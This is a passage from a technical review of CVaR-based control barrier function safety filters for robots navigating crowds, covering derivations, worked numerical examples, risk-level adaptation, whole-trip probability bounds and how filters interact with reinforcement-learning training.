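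The safety theorem follows by induction. From any state the robot reaches, the CVaR of the next value of h is at least ρ times the current value, so after one step it is at least ρh(x₀). Taking the CVaR of both sides preserves the inequality, because CVaR never falls when the quantity inside it rises, and the constant ρ can be moved outside the CVaR. After two steps, the CVaR of the CVaR of h is therefore at least ρ²h(x₀), and after t steps the t-fold nested CVaR is at least ρᵗh(x₀), which is nonnegative if the robot started safe. Because a nested CVaR is not a probability, bounding the probability of a safe trip takes a separate argument ("What a per-step risk limit guarantees over a whole trip").

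The proof assumes that the disturbance at each step comes from the same finite set with the same probabilities, independently of the past. That is a strong assumption for pedestrians, because someone who has just turned left will probably keep walking left for the next second.

Ahmadi and colleagues tested the method with uncertainty in the robot's own motion rather than in the motion of obstacles. They used a detailed simulation of Cassie, a two-legged robot, walking near fixed walls. The random term was the difference between the robot's actual steps and those predicted by a simple linear model. They bounded this difference using several hours of simulated walking. With a wall 1 m ahead, the original controller walked the robot into it. A nearly risk-neutral filter with β = 0.999 stopped the robot at the wall, but model error still carried it past the boundary. With β = 0.1, the robot stayed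 clear. These are individual demonstrations without collision rates. The work appeared in a journal the following year as *Risk-Averse Control via CVaR Barrier Functions* (2021).

For several obstacles, Ahmadi and colleagues apply the condition to the smallest barrier value, which covers all the obstacles jointly. The crowd studies from Michigan instead impose one CVaR constraint per obstacle. This is easier to compute, but it limits the risk from each person separately, so the combined risk can exceed the limit set for each one.

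### Computing CVaR from samples

The definition of CVaR is awkward inside an optimization, because the threshold VaR_β(H) itself depends on the action. Rockafellar and Uryasev removed this difficulty with a formula in which the threshold is a free variable. For a safety value it reads

CVaR_β(H) = max over η of { η − (1/β) E[max(0, η − H)] }

If η sits below the worst outcomes, the second term is zero and raising η increases the total. Once more than a fraction β of the outcomes lies below η, raising it further costs more than it gains. The maximum is therefore at η = VaR_β(H). (Wang and colleagues (2025) write the same formula with ζ = −η and a minus sign in front.)

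If ten equally likely samples of H are −0.4, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.0, and β = 0.2, then CVaR is the average of the lowest two, −0.1. The formula gives the same value. At η = 0.2, only the sample at −0.4 lies below η, by 0.6, so CVaR is 0.2 − (1/0.2)(0.6/10) = −0.1. Nine of the ten samples are positive, so this action would satisfy a chance constraint at the same β, but it violates the CVaR constraint because its CVaR is negative.

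A constraint of the form "the maximum over η is at least c" holds whenever some η reaches c. The solver can therefore choose η along with the action. To remove the inner maximum, give each sample j, with probability pⱼ, an extra variable sⱼ and require

sⱼ ≥ 0, sⱼ ≥ η − Hⱼ, and η − (1/β) Σ pⱼsⱼ ≥ c.

If each Hⱼ is linear in the action, all of these are linear and the filter is still a QP. With the correct sign, the linear barrier and linear walking model that Ahmadi and colleagues used give a convex problem. They treated it as a difference of convex functions, which is harder to solve, and their solver finds only local solutions.

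The 2025 crowd controller lacks this linear structure because the squared distance at the next step is quadratic in the acceleration and the dynamic zone adds another nonlinear term. The extra variables make the CVaR part linear in H, but the whole problem is still not a QP.

Samples can represent any distribution, including one known only from data. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) pairs samples of the vehicle's own position with samples of the obstacle's, so the constraint also accounts for localization error. But a small sample estimates the tail poorly. With 100 equally likely samples and β = 0.01, CVaR is the value of the single worst sample, which can change a lot with a new draw. Every obstacle also needs its own samples and extra variables, which add to the solve time ("Computing time on the robot and in training").

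### The Gaussian formula

If H follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, CVaR has a closed form. Write H = μ + σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable with density φ and cumulative distribution Φ. The worst fraction β of outcomes are those with Z below z = Φ⁻¹(β). The average of Z over this tail is (1/β) times the integral of tφ(t) up to z. Because the derivative of φ(t) is −tφ(t), the integral equals −φ(z), and so

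CVaR_β(H) = μ − κσ, with κ = φ(Φ⁻¹(β))/β

*Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) gives the same derivation. The multiplier κ is 0.80 at β = 0.5, 1.75 at β = 0.1 and 2.67 at β = 0.01.

In the worked example, the obstacle's velocity has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, and H changes by 4 for each 1 m/s of obstacle speed, so σ = 0.8. The mean is −4vₓ − 1. At β = 0.5 the constraint is

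−4vₓ − 1 − 0.80 × 0.8 ≥ 0, or vₓ ≤ −0.41 m/s.

The required retreat speed rises from 0.25 m/s without uncertainty to 0.60 m/s at β = 0.1 and 0.78 m/s at β = 0.01.

The extra retreat speed is κ times the standard deviation of the approach speed, here 0.16 m/s at β = 0.5 and 0.35 m/s at β = 0.1. For this barrier and a velocity-controlled robot, it is the same at every distance, so it also affects how close the robot can get to a person who is standing still on average. Without uncertainty, the filter let the robot creep toward contact. With a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s and β = 0.1, the permitted approach speed reaches zero when the centres are 1.41 m apart, which leaves a clearance of 41 cm. Only uncertainty along the line between the two centres contributes to σ, so a person who may drift sideways but not closer adds nothing to it at that instant.

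The formula also shows that a CVaR constraint is stricter than a chance constraint with the same β. At β = 0.1, a retreat of 0.60 m/s leaves a 4% chance that H is negative. At β = 0.5, the chance is 21%. For a single bell curve, a CVaR constraint is therefore equivalent to a chance constraint with a smaller β. It adds no information about severity, because the mean and standard deviation already determine the whole tail. The two constraints differ by more than the value of β only for other distributions, such as the one for the possible runner.

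### When an obstacle may do one of several things

A single Gaussian poorly describes a person who might walk straight on or swerve. *Reinforcement Learning for Risk Adaptation via Differentiable CVaR Barrier Functions* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the current version of *DiffCVaR*, uses a Gaussian mixture. Each simulated obstacle continues in its social-force direction with probability 0.6 and swerves left or right with probability 0.2 each. The standard deviation is 0.1 for the forward mode and 0.2 for each side mode.

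An exact CVaR for the mixture requires a numerical search for its VaR. Wang and colleagues avoid the search by imposing the Gaussian constraint on each mode separately:

CVaR_β(H_m) ≥ 0 for every mode m

Enforcing the CVaR constraint for each mode is enough to satisfy the chance constraint. Each mode's constraint implies that H is nonnegative with probability at least 1 − β if the obstacle follows that mode. The overall probability is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how likely each mode is, so it is also at least 1 − β. The modes may have different risk levels β_m, provided that their average, with the same weights, equals β.

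Written out for one mode, the constraint is

∇ₓh·[f(x) + g(x)u] ≥ −α₀h − ∇ₒh·v_m + κσ_m

where ∇ₓh and ∇ₒh are the gradients of h with respect to the robot's and the obstacle's state, v_m is the obstacle's mean velocity in mode m, and σ_m is the standard deviation of H in that mode. The action u appears only on the left, and only linearly. The quantity σ_m depends on where the robot and obstacle are now and on the predicted spread of the obstacle's velocity, but not on the action. The constraint therefore has the same form a·u ≥ b as before, and uncertainty only raises b. This would change if the uncertainty were in the robot's own response to commands, since σ_m would then vary with u.

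For the wheeled robot, Wang and colleagues measure distance from a point slightly ahead of the robot's centre. Turning moves this point sideways, so both the forward speed and the turning rate can appear in the constraint.

The constraints for all modes of one obstacle have the same left-hand side, so their boundaries are parallel and only the constraint with the largest b has any effect. With equal risk levels, the mode probabilities have no effect on the constraint, so a swerve with a 1% chance restricts the robot exactly as much as one with a 60% chance.

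Suppose the person in the worked example may walk at 1 m/s or at 1.5 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s either way. At β = 0.1, the faster mode requires a retreat of 1.10 m/s, however unlikely that mode is. The exact mixture CVaR would require about 0.91 m/s if the faster mode were 20% likely, and only 0.63 m/s if it were 1% likely. Ignoring the probabilities is useful if the predictor estimates them badly, but in a crowd it makes the robot give up a lot of space. Giving rare modes a larger β_m would recover some of that space.

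The method also loses part of CVaR's appeal, because nonnegative CVaR in every mode does not imply nonnegative CVaR for the mixture. For example, two equally likely modes could both just meet the constraint at β = 0.1, one with H practically zero in all outcomes and the other with a wide spread in H. H is negative in 4% of the wide mode's outcomes. The worst 10% of the mixture then consists of these negative values and others close to zero, so its average is negative. Wang and colleagues therefore claim only that the chance constraint holds. If that is the goal, one could impose the Gaussian chance constraint on each mode directly. It is also linear in the action, and it is less strict. For the faster mode above, it would require 1.01 m/s instead of 1.10 m/s.

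### Taking the smallest feasible risk level

A fixed β has to suit both an empty corner and a dense group. If β is small, the QP may have no solution when people are close. If β is large, the robot takes risks even when it has plenty of room. The 2025 study by Wang and colleagues chooses β again at every step, by taking the smallest value for which some permitted action exists:

β_k = min{β in (0, β_u] : some action meets every constraint}

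The controller tests a list of candidate values in parallel and uses the smallest that works. Wang and colleagues set the upper limit β_u to 0.5.

With the person approaching at 1 m/s and the same standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, β = 0.1 would require the robot to retreat at 0.60 m/s. The robot that can reverse at no more than 0.5 m/s cannot do this, so the rule raises β until the required retreat falls to 0.5 m/s, at about β = 0.26. Full reverse is then the only permitted motion along the line between them. Whenever the rule has to raise β, it leaves the policy almost no choice, and the robot makes the most evasive move it can. A fixed β of 0.5 would have let it retreat at 0.41 m/s. If the person approached at 1.3 m/s on average, even the mean constraint would require 0.55 m/s, so no β would make the constraint feasible.

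CVaR rises with β, so an action that meets the constraint at β_k also meets it at β_u. The formal guarantee is therefore the one for β_u. With β_u = 0.5, the guarantee is only that each step's safety condition holds with probability at least one half. The actual risk is lower whenever the rule yields a smaller β, but this does not establish a fixed risk bound below β_u.

Wang and colleagues also raise the upper limit when the dynamic zone is active, reasoning that the enlarged radius already provides some margin. Their derivation treats the enlargement at the next step as known, but that enlargement depends on the obstacle's uncertain next position, so the equivalence they state is approximate.

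### How the adaptive rule performed

The table combines the main five-obstacle test, which used 120 configurations, with an ablation that keeps the dynamic zone but fixes β. CrowdNav++ is a learned policy that predicts where people intend to go and has no safety filter.

| Method | Success | Collision | Feasible throughout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dynamic zone, adaptive β | 0.917 | 0.058 | 1.000 |
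| Dynamic zone, β = 0.01 | 0.681 | 0.007 | 0.689 |
| Dynamic zone, β = 0.99 | 0.741 | 0.052 | 0.793 |
| Distance, β = 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Distance, β = 0.99 | 0.575 | 0.108 | 0.683 |
| CrowdNav++ | 0.833 | 0.167 | – |

The most striking contrast in success rate is between 0.917 for the full method and 0.008 (one configuration out of 120) for the distance barrier at β = 0.01. The two differ in both the barrier and the risk rule, and a single step without a solution disqualified a run. In every fixed-β row, the success and collision rates add up to the feasible share, apart from rounding, so runs with an infeasible step count as neither successes nor collisions. The zero collision rate for the distance barrier at β = 0.01 therefore describes a single run.

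The noise makes the constraint hard to satisfy when β is small. At β = 0.01, a standard deviation of 5 cm gives a CVaR margin of about 13 cm, but the robot can shift its next position by only 1.5 cm. Once it is near an obstacle, it can therefore do little to meet the constraint.

The rows with the dynamic zone isolate the effect of β. Adapting β raised the success rate from 0.741 to 0.917 compared with β = 0.99, at about the same collision rate. Compared with β = 0.01, it raised success by 24 points, but with more collisions. The gain over β = 0.99 comes from feasibility. In any given state, the constraint is easier to meet at β = 0.99 than at a lower β, so the difference must come from which states the robot reaches. A cautious β early on keeps it out of states where no action satisfies the constraint.

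CrowdNav++ is the closest competitor, and its success rate of 0.833 does not depend on how infeasible steps are counted. The 8-point gap is at the edge of what chance could produce with 120 runs. CrowdNav++ also had an easier task in one respect, because its robot could move in any direction and was not subject to the acceleration model. When Wang and colleagues removed the noise, CrowdNav++ had the highest success rate. In that case, CVaR at every β equals the known value of H, so the adaptive rule has no effect.

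The advantage did not carry over to the group's later tests with 20 obstacles and mixture uncertainty. In the 2026 study, which uses a squared-distance barrier and counts a run as successful whenever the robot reaches the goal, a velocity-controlled robot succeeded in 67.6% of runs with the adaptive rule, 67.6% with a fixed β, and 67.0% with a plain CBF filter that ignores uncertainty. For the wheeled robot, the rates were 56.2%, 58.6% and 61.4%, respectively. With 500 runs per method, none of these differences is clearly larger than chance would produce, and the results provide no evidence that adapting β helps by itself. Wang and colleagues now let the policy choose β instead ("Learning through the filter: differentiable quadratic programs").

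### When the predicted distribution may be wrong

All of these constraints depend on a predicted distribution, and in the 2026 tests the simulator supplies the true one. Distributionally robust methods require the constraint to hold for every distribution in a set around the prediction. Kishida's set contains all distributions with a given mean and covariance. For a barrier that is linear in the state, using this set replaces κ with √((1 − β)/β), which is 3 at β = 0.1, so the retreat speed in the worked example rises from 0.60 to 0.85 m/s. The constraint stays linear in the action. For such barriers, the worst-case CVaR constraint is also equivalent to the worst-case chance constraint, so using CVaR is no longer more conservative.

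Another common set contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance ε of the samples, which means every distribution that can be reached from the sampled one by moving probability an average distance of at most ε. The worst distribution in this set puts all of that movement into the worst fraction β of outcomes, which shifts the tail average by ε/β. At β = 0.1, an ε of 0.02 m/s therefore adds 0.2 m/s to the required retreat. *DR2-MPPI* (2026) describes its correction as equivalent to extra clearance. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control Barrier Function using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Chriat and Sun, 2023) applies the idea to a CBF condition and tests it in simulation. *Sensor-Based Distributionally Robust Control for Safe Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (Long, Yi and colleagues, 2024) builds its constraint directly from noisy sensor readings and tests it on real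 wheeled robots.

Safaoui and Summers tested their filter with predictions of the wrong shape. The predictions were Gaussian, but the simulated obstacle moved with heavier-tailed Laplace noise of the same mean and covariance. In 300 runs of each of three encounters, filters based on the mean and on plain CVaR had collisions, with worst overlaps of about 0.45 and 0.22 m respectively, while the robust version had none. But the settings favoured the robust version. All three filters tolerated an average intrusion of up to 0.1 m, so plain CVaR could permit overlaps even with a perfect prediction. With ε = 0.05 and a tail fraction of 0.2, the robust correction adds 0.25 m of clearance, which more than cancels that tolerance. A plain CVaR filter with the same extra clearance would have been a fairer comparison. In theory, enough samples guarantee that the true distribution lies in the set with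 high probability. Safaoui and Summers find this guarantee too conservative to use and recommend tuning ε by experiment. *DR2-MPPI* also sets its radii empirically and claims no safety guarantee.

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to bound its next one, without assuming a distribution. Suppose a robot has recorded 99 cases of how much faster people approached than predicted. If the next case is statistically interchangeable with these, its error will be no larger than the 90th smallest of them with probability at least 90%. The filter can add that error to the predicted speed and treat the result as a worst case. The bound works like a VaR estimated from data, so it does not reflect how large the remaining 10% of errors are. Pedestrians also react to the robot, which can make new errors unlike the recorded ones. Adaptive versions adjust the bound as errors come in, and *Safety-Critical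 Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) combines such a method with a CBF. In the workshop paper *Adaptive Risk Control for Social Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments*, Wang, Kim and colleagues point out that conformal bounds at high confidence are often so wide that the optimization has no solution. They propose using the conformal bound as the range of possible motions and the adaptive rule to set β within it, but they did not test this combination, as their simulations used a fixed range.

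## What a per-step risk limit guarantees over a whole trip

The CVaR constraint limits the risk at a single step. A 10-second trip with 0.1-second steps has 100 of them, and the robot has to complete them all without hitting anyone. Wang and colleagues (2026) derive a lower bound on the probability that it does. The core of their argument also appears in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025), which treats systems that move in discrete steps. The 2026 study also covers multiple obstacles and the time between steps.

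### From one step to a whole trip

Let β_i be the risk level for obstacle i, and let β now be the sum of these levels over all obstacles in the QP. The CVaR constraints ensure that the CBF condition H_i ≥ 0 holds for obstacle i with probability at least 1 − β_i. The chance that it fails for at least one obstacle is at most the sum of the separate chances (the union bound), so all the conditions hold together with probability at least 1 − β, whether or not the obstacles move independently.

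If the robot starts a step safely and every condition holds throughout the step, then no h can become negative. A robot that has been safe so far therefore stays safe for one more step with probability at least 1 − β. Multiplying these conditional probabilities over K steps gives

P(safe for the whole trip) ≥ (1 − β)ᴷ

To keep the risk for the whole trip below ε, it is enough to choose β ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/K).

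### What the proof assumes

The predicted distribution of each obstacle's motion has to be correct at every step, given everything that has happened so far, and not just on average over many people. If someone keeps walking faster than predicted, the distribution may be wrong for that person at every step.

The conditions also have to hold between the moments when the filter runs. Wang and colleagues assume that they do. This is justified if the robot holds its action constant during the step, H changes at a rate of at most L, and H ≥ LΔt at the start of the step with probability 1 − β_i. However, their QP only requires H ≥ 0 at the start. In the worked example, if an outcome just meets this requirement at 2 m, the gap closes at 0.75 m/s and H falls to −0.18 after 0.1 seconds. Retreating about 4 cm/s faster would prevent this. A shorter time step also reduces the problem, but it increases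 K. Running the same filter twice as often with the same β squares the bound, so a 95% guarantee becomes 90%.

Every relevant obstacle has to be in the QP. In the 2026 study, the QP includes at most the three nearest of the 20 obstacles. Leaving out the others matters little within a single step, because a robot and an obstacle that both move at 1.5 m/s get at most 30 cm closer in 0.1 seconds. But an obstacle that enters the QP late may already be too close for any action to satisfy its constraint.

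Finally, the deployed filter's QP includes slack variables, and the risk limit is proven only for steps where the solution meets the constraints without using them (see "When no permitted action is safe: infeasibility, slack and standstill").

The policy also chooses an extra safety margin around each obstacle at every step, so the barrier function keeps changing. This is harmless because a larger margin lowers h by a constant without affecting ḣ during the step, so any action that meets the condition with the margin also meets it without the margin.

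The wheeled robot's barrier applies the ordinary combined radius to a point offset ahead of the robot's centre, so the centre can be closer to an obstacle than h indicates, by up to the length of the offset. Therefore, h ≥ 0 rules out contact only if the extra margin is at least as large as the offset, and the policy may set that margin to zero.

### The bound at the deployed settings

Wang and colleagues cap the total risk budget at β = 0.5 per step. Successful trips by the wheeled robot took 14.4 seconds on average in the ablation tests, or 144 steps. The guaranteed probability of a safe trip is therefore

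0.5¹⁴⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴

The main comparison gives an average of only 6.86 seconds for the same policy. That raises the bound to about 2 × 10⁻²¹, which is still practically zero.

A tighter bound uses the Gaussian shape of each mode. For one obstacle at β = 0.5, the CVaR constraint allows a 21% chance that H is negative, so the bound becomes 0.79¹⁴⁴, or about 10⁻¹⁵. The policy may choose a β below the cap, but even if it chose 0.1 at every step, the basic bound would be only 3 × 10⁻⁷.

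For a 95% chance of a safe 144-step trip, the formula requires β = 1 − 0.95^(1/144), or about 0.00036 per step. Dividing this equally gives each obstacle a limit of about 0.00012 if there are three obstacles, or 0.000018 if there are 20.

The table shows the effect on the worked example, with a combined radius of 1 m and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s in each person's velocity. Both rows split the budget equally among three people. The retreat speeds are for a person 2 m away. The last column gives the smallest distance between the centres of two people with zero mean velocity that lets the robot pass midway between them.

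| Total β per step | Retreat, person at 1 m/s | Retreat, person at 1.5 m/s | Narrowest passable gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.55 m/s | 1.05 m/s | 2.7 m |
| 0.00036 | 1.03 m/s | 1.53 m/s | 4.1 m |

When the faster person is 2 m away, the QP has no solution for a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s, because the robot would have to retreat at 1.53 m/s. The gaps between people are an even bigger problem. Twenty people spread evenly over the 12 m square would stand about 2.7 m apart, so the robot could barely pass between neighbours at β = 0.5 and could not pass at β = 0.00036. People with smaller radii would leave more room. The Gaussian version of the bound helps little, since it only lowers the 1.03 m/s to 0.98 m/s.

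The theorem is correct under its assumptions, and it would give a useful guarantee to a designer who could meet them with a very small β. At the settings Wang and colleagues tested, it guarantees almost nothing about a whole trip. A smaller β would tighten the bound, but it would also make the QP infeasible at more steps, and the theorem does not cover those steps.

Mestres and colleagues found a similar trade-off in simulation, where the conditions that led to fewer violations generally became infeasible at lower noise. They compared several ways of enforcing a per-step limit on a robot moving down a corridor 1 m wide while random disturbances pushed it sideways. A condition based on the mean and an upper limit on h became infeasible once the disturbance had a standard deviation of 0.03 m per step. A condition that required safety for each of 113 sampled disturbances stayed feasible until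 0.21 m. An older condition that constrains only the mean stayed feasible until 0.25 m but did not meet the required level of safety.

### Why the robot can do much better than the bound

Wang and colleagues' wheeled robot reached its goal in about two thirds of runs ("Learning through the filter: differentiable quadratic programs"). This is consistent with a bound of 10⁻⁴⁴, which is only a lower limit.

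Much of the difference arises because, in the proof, a trip no longer counts as safe once the CBF condition fails, even if there is no collision. The condition fails when h falls faster than the allowed rate, which may happen while the robot is still far from anyone.

Suppose the policy keeps steering the robot toward a person whose velocity averages zero, again with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. At β = 0.5, the filter holds the robot at a clearance of about 17 cm. The condition fails in 21% of steps, or about 30 out of 144. But the person moves only about 2 cm per step, and the filter backs the robot away whenever the gap shrinks. If the person's velocity is redrawn independently at each step, the chance of contact during the trip is 1% to 2% by a rough calculation. The Gaussian bound for the same trip allows a collision probability of nearly 100%.

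This low risk depends on the random movements cancelling out. If the person instead drew one random velocity at the start and kept it, there would be a 21% chance that it exceeded the filter's allowance and the robot failed to keep clear. The filter's distribution would be correct only for the first step, because it would ignore how the person had already moved.

The proof also assumes that every step uses the full risk budget. In practice, an obstacle on the far side of the room uses almost none of its share, because the nominal action already satisfies its constraint by a wide margin. The union bound is another worst case, since it adds up the obstacles' failure probabilities as if no two failures ever coincided.

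The same pattern appears in the corridor simulation, where a 10% risk limit per step over a 20-step trip guarantees only a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, probability of a safe trip. In 400 runs per method, the share of unsafe runs was far below the permitted 88%. Mestres and colleagues attribute the difference to limited knowledge of the disturbance, approximations that make the constraints easier to solve, and using a condition at each state instead of information about the whole path.

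They also tested one of their filters on a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, as it crossed a slippery sideways-sloping ramp. They first recorded 5,000 steps of disturbance data on the same course. The robot stayed within the limits in four of five runs, while an unfiltered controller and a CBF filter that ignored the disturbance consistently failed. The course had no moving obstacles, and an external camera system supplied the robot's position. Five runs are also too few to check a probability.

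### What nested CVaR safety means for a trip

Ahmadi and colleagues call a robot CVaR-safe if the t-fold nested CVaR from their theorem is nonnegative at every future step t. Wang and colleagues (2025) use the same definition for their adaptive rule.

A simple case shows how strict this can be. Suppose the disturbance at each step is bad with probability β and good otherwise, and a bad disturbance always leaves the robot worse off. Each CVaR then depends only on the bad outcome, so the nested value is the value of h after t bad disturbances in a row. With β = 0.1 and t = 5, the probability of this sequence is one in 100,000. If h is nonnegative even after those five bad disturbances, the robot is certain to be safe at step 5.

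For other distributions, the definition guarantees much less. If we replace each layer in turn with the chance constraint it implies, we can conclude only that h is nonnegative at step t with probability at least (1 − β)ᵗ. At β = 0.5, this bound is below 0.1% after ten steps. "CVaR-safe at level β" therefore does not mean "safe with probability 1 − β".

The definition also considers each step separately. Suppose there are ten equally likely runs of ten steps, each unsafe at a different step. The robot is then safe with probability 90% at every step, but no run is safe throughout. The constraint the controller enforces, however, limits the risk of going from a safe state to an unsafe one at the next step. The product argument therefore applies, and the robot stays safe at all sampled times in a trip of K steps with probability at least (1 − β)ᴷ.

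### Bounds that use the whole path

A bound can be much stronger if it takes account of how random errors cancel. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, use Freedman's inequality, which limits how far a sum of random errors with zero mean can drift. Their condition is on the mean: the expected next value of h must be at least ρ times the current value. They also assume that the variance of h in one step is at most σ², and that h never falls more than δ below its expected value. The probability of leaving the safe set within K steps is then at most

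(ξ²/(λ + ξ²))^(λ + ξ²) · e^λ, with λ = ρᴷh(x₀)/δ and ξ² = Kσ²/δ²

Here λ is the margin that remains on average, measured in units of the largest one-step surprise, and ξ² is the accumulated variance in the same units. The typical drift grows with the square root of K.

Let h be the clearance in metres, starting at 1 m. Suppose σ is 2 cm per step, δ is 6 cm, and the clearance does not shrink on average, so ρ = 1. The probability of contact over 144 steps is then at most 0.13%. An older bound, based on Ville's inequality, requires an upper limit on h. If that limit is 2 m, the older bound on the probability is 50%.

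The advantage disappears if the robot is allowed to approach the obstacle. With ρ = 0.99, the Freedman bound rises to 64%. With ρ = 0.9, which corresponds to the earlier gain of 1 per second and 0.1-second steps, it is nearly 100%, because the average margin may shrink to almost nothing. A robot in a crowd constantly approaches and passes people, so it would need a more detailed account of its path to benefit from this bound. Wang and colleagues (2025) also object that such bounds constrain average behaviour and give no guarantee at each step.

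Cosner and colleagues compared their bound with simulations, including 5,000 trials of a simplified two-legged robot walking around a fixed obstacle. The bound was conservative, but much less so than a worst-case analysis.

### Why safety with probability one is rarely possible

If unbounded noise acts at every step, no choice of bound can remove the dependence on trip length. In a minimal example from Cosner and colleagues, the safe region runs from −1 to 1. The system can choose its next position freely, but a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 is then added. Even if the system aims for the centre every time, it has about a 32% chance of leaving the region at each step. Its chance of staying inside for ten steps is about 2%, and over an unlimited time it is certain to leave.

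For systems with continuous random motion, *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) claimed that a CBF could avoid this problem. According to its theorem, the system stays safe forever with probability one if the expected rate of change of h is at least −h whenever h is positive.

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) uses a simple counterexample to show that these functions do not guarantee safety with probability one. In the example, x follows Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, with no control, and h = x. The expected rate of change of h is zero, which is above −h for every positive h, so the barrier condition holds. But x still eventually becomes negative with certainty. If it starts at 1 and its variance grows by 1 per second, the probability that it reaches zero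 within one second is about 32%.

The error was in an induction over time. Clark's proof divided time into intervals that ended whenever h crossed a chosen level, and showed that a bound held on each interval in turn. But once Brownian motion reaches a level, it immediately crosses it infinitely often. Every interval after the first crossing therefore has zero length, and the proof doesn't cover any later time.

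So and colleagues also gave a valid proof for a different type of barrier, which grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set. The proof requires the push away from the edge to grow without limit, and fast enough, as the robot approaches the edge. If h is the clearance in metres and random motion alone would spread the position by 0.2 m in one second, the robot's speed away from the edge must be at least 0.04/(2h) m/s. That is 2 m/s at a clearance of 1 cm and 20 m/s at 1 mm, so a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s cannot have this guarantee.

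Clark (2025), in *Author's Reply to ‘Comment(s) on “Control barrier functions for stochastic systems”’*, agreed that the theorem was incorrect and gave a corrected proof for the barrier that grows to infinity. By then, at least five other papers had relied on the false result. Wang and colleagues' finite-trip bound does not depend on that result, because they multiply probabilities over a fixed number of steps and do not claim safety with probability one.

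## Filtering actions in training, at run time, or both

The bounds on a whole trip apply to the actions that the robot executes, so they hold however well the policy was trained, provided that a filter corrects every action that needs it. Training affects how often the policy proposes actions that need correcting, and how well the robot does its task when the filter intervenes. Designers have therefore included the filter in training in several ways. Some designers then remove it before deployment, which also removes the guarantee.

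### Four arrangements

The designer adds a post-hoc filter only at deployment. During training, the simulator executes the policy's nominal action unchanged, and the learning algorithm credits that action with the rewards that follow.

A designer can also run the filter during training and keep it at run time. The simulator then executes the corrected action, but the learner usually attributes the result to the nominal action, so the filter becomes part of the environment. If the policy outputs 1.5 m/s and the filter reduces this to 0.75 m/s, the learner records that an output of 1.5 m/s moved the robot 7.5 cm in a tenth of a second. *FAITH* (2026) trains a task policy this way, with a learned filter and no safety term in the task reward.

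*CBF-RL* also executes corrected actions in training but removes the filter at deployment. *DODGER* computes the correction at every training step, but the simulated robot follows the nominal action and the correction affects only the learning signals.

| Arrangement | Executed in training | Credited by the learner | Executed at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc filter | Nominal | Nominal | Corrected |
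| Filter in training and deployment | Corrected | Usually nominal | Corrected |
| Filter in training only | Corrected | Nominal | Nominal |
| Filter computed but never executed | Nominal | Nominal | Nominal |

A differentiable safety layer is a variant in which the learner also uses the filter's gradients ("Learning through the filter: differentiable quadratic programs").

### The cost of adding a filter afterwards

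A policy trained without a filter may keep steering the robot toward a gap that the filter blocks. The robot can then jitter at the edge of the permitted region, a behavior control engineers call chattering.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured this loss in performance on a small simulated drone flying a figure-eight. The constraints confined the drone to a space 5% smaller than the figure, so it could not follow the path exactly without breaking them. The filter plans 20 steps ahead instead of using a CBF, but like a CBF filter, it looks for the smallest correction that keeps the drone safe. The highest possible return was 250. A policy trained without the filter, and without any penalty for breaking the constraints, scored 222.1 on its own and 200.2 once the filter was added. A policy trained and run with the filter scored 214.1, and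 its commands changed less than half as fast.

However, a simple penalty recovered most of that loss. A policy that trained without the filter but lost reward for breaking the constraints scored 210.3 when the filter was added later, and its commands were even smoother. The remaining gap of about four points is small next to standard deviations of about 14. On a real drone, with five flights per method and a maximum return of 375, the three kinds of training gave 263.5 (no filter or penalty), 311.7 (penalty only) and 316.1 (filter). The filter had a clearer advantage during training, where it cut the share of steps that broke a constraint from 82.8% to 0.22% in simulation. This reduction matters much more when the robot learns on real hardware than when it crashes only in a simulator.

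### Which action gets the credit

Which action is credited depends on how the policy learns. Most systems in this section use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an on-policy algorithm, which means it learns only from actions the current policy has sampled.

Suppose the policy proposes speeds around 1.5 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, and the filter executes 0.75 m/s instead. The executed speed is 7.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the policy would almost never have sampled it. If the learner recorded that speed as the policy's action and the step went slightly worse than expected, the basic policy-gradient update would push the policy away from 0.75 m/s, toward even higher speeds. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore state that an on-policy learner must store the nominal action, which is the one the policy proposed before filtering.

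An off-policy algorithm can learn from actions that another policy chose, so it can store either the action its own policy proposed or the filter's corrected action. Storing the corrected action treats it as an expert demonstration. The critic then learns what safe actions lead to, but it has no data on unsafe ones, so its estimates for them are unreliable.

### Many proposals, one correction

Crediting the nominal action creates a different problem, because the filter can turn several proposals into the same action. In the first worked example, with a still obstacle 2 m ahead, it reduces proposals of 0.8, 1.5 and 5 m/s to 0.75 m/s. All three lead to the same next state and reward, so training doesn't favor 0.8 over 5 m/s. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They prove that a perfectly accurate critic would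 give the same value to actions along the direction of the correction, which leaves the policy without a gradient back toward the safe actions.

Crowds make this worse. In the earlier example with two still obstacles, the closest permitted action to (1.5, 1.5) m/s was (0.75, 1.25) m/s, at the corner where the two constraints meet. The filter maps every proposal in a wedge, including (1, 2) m/s, to that corner, so changing the proposed speed or direction within the wedge doesn't change the executed action.

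The usual remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the squared correction:

r′ = r − w‖ū − u‖²

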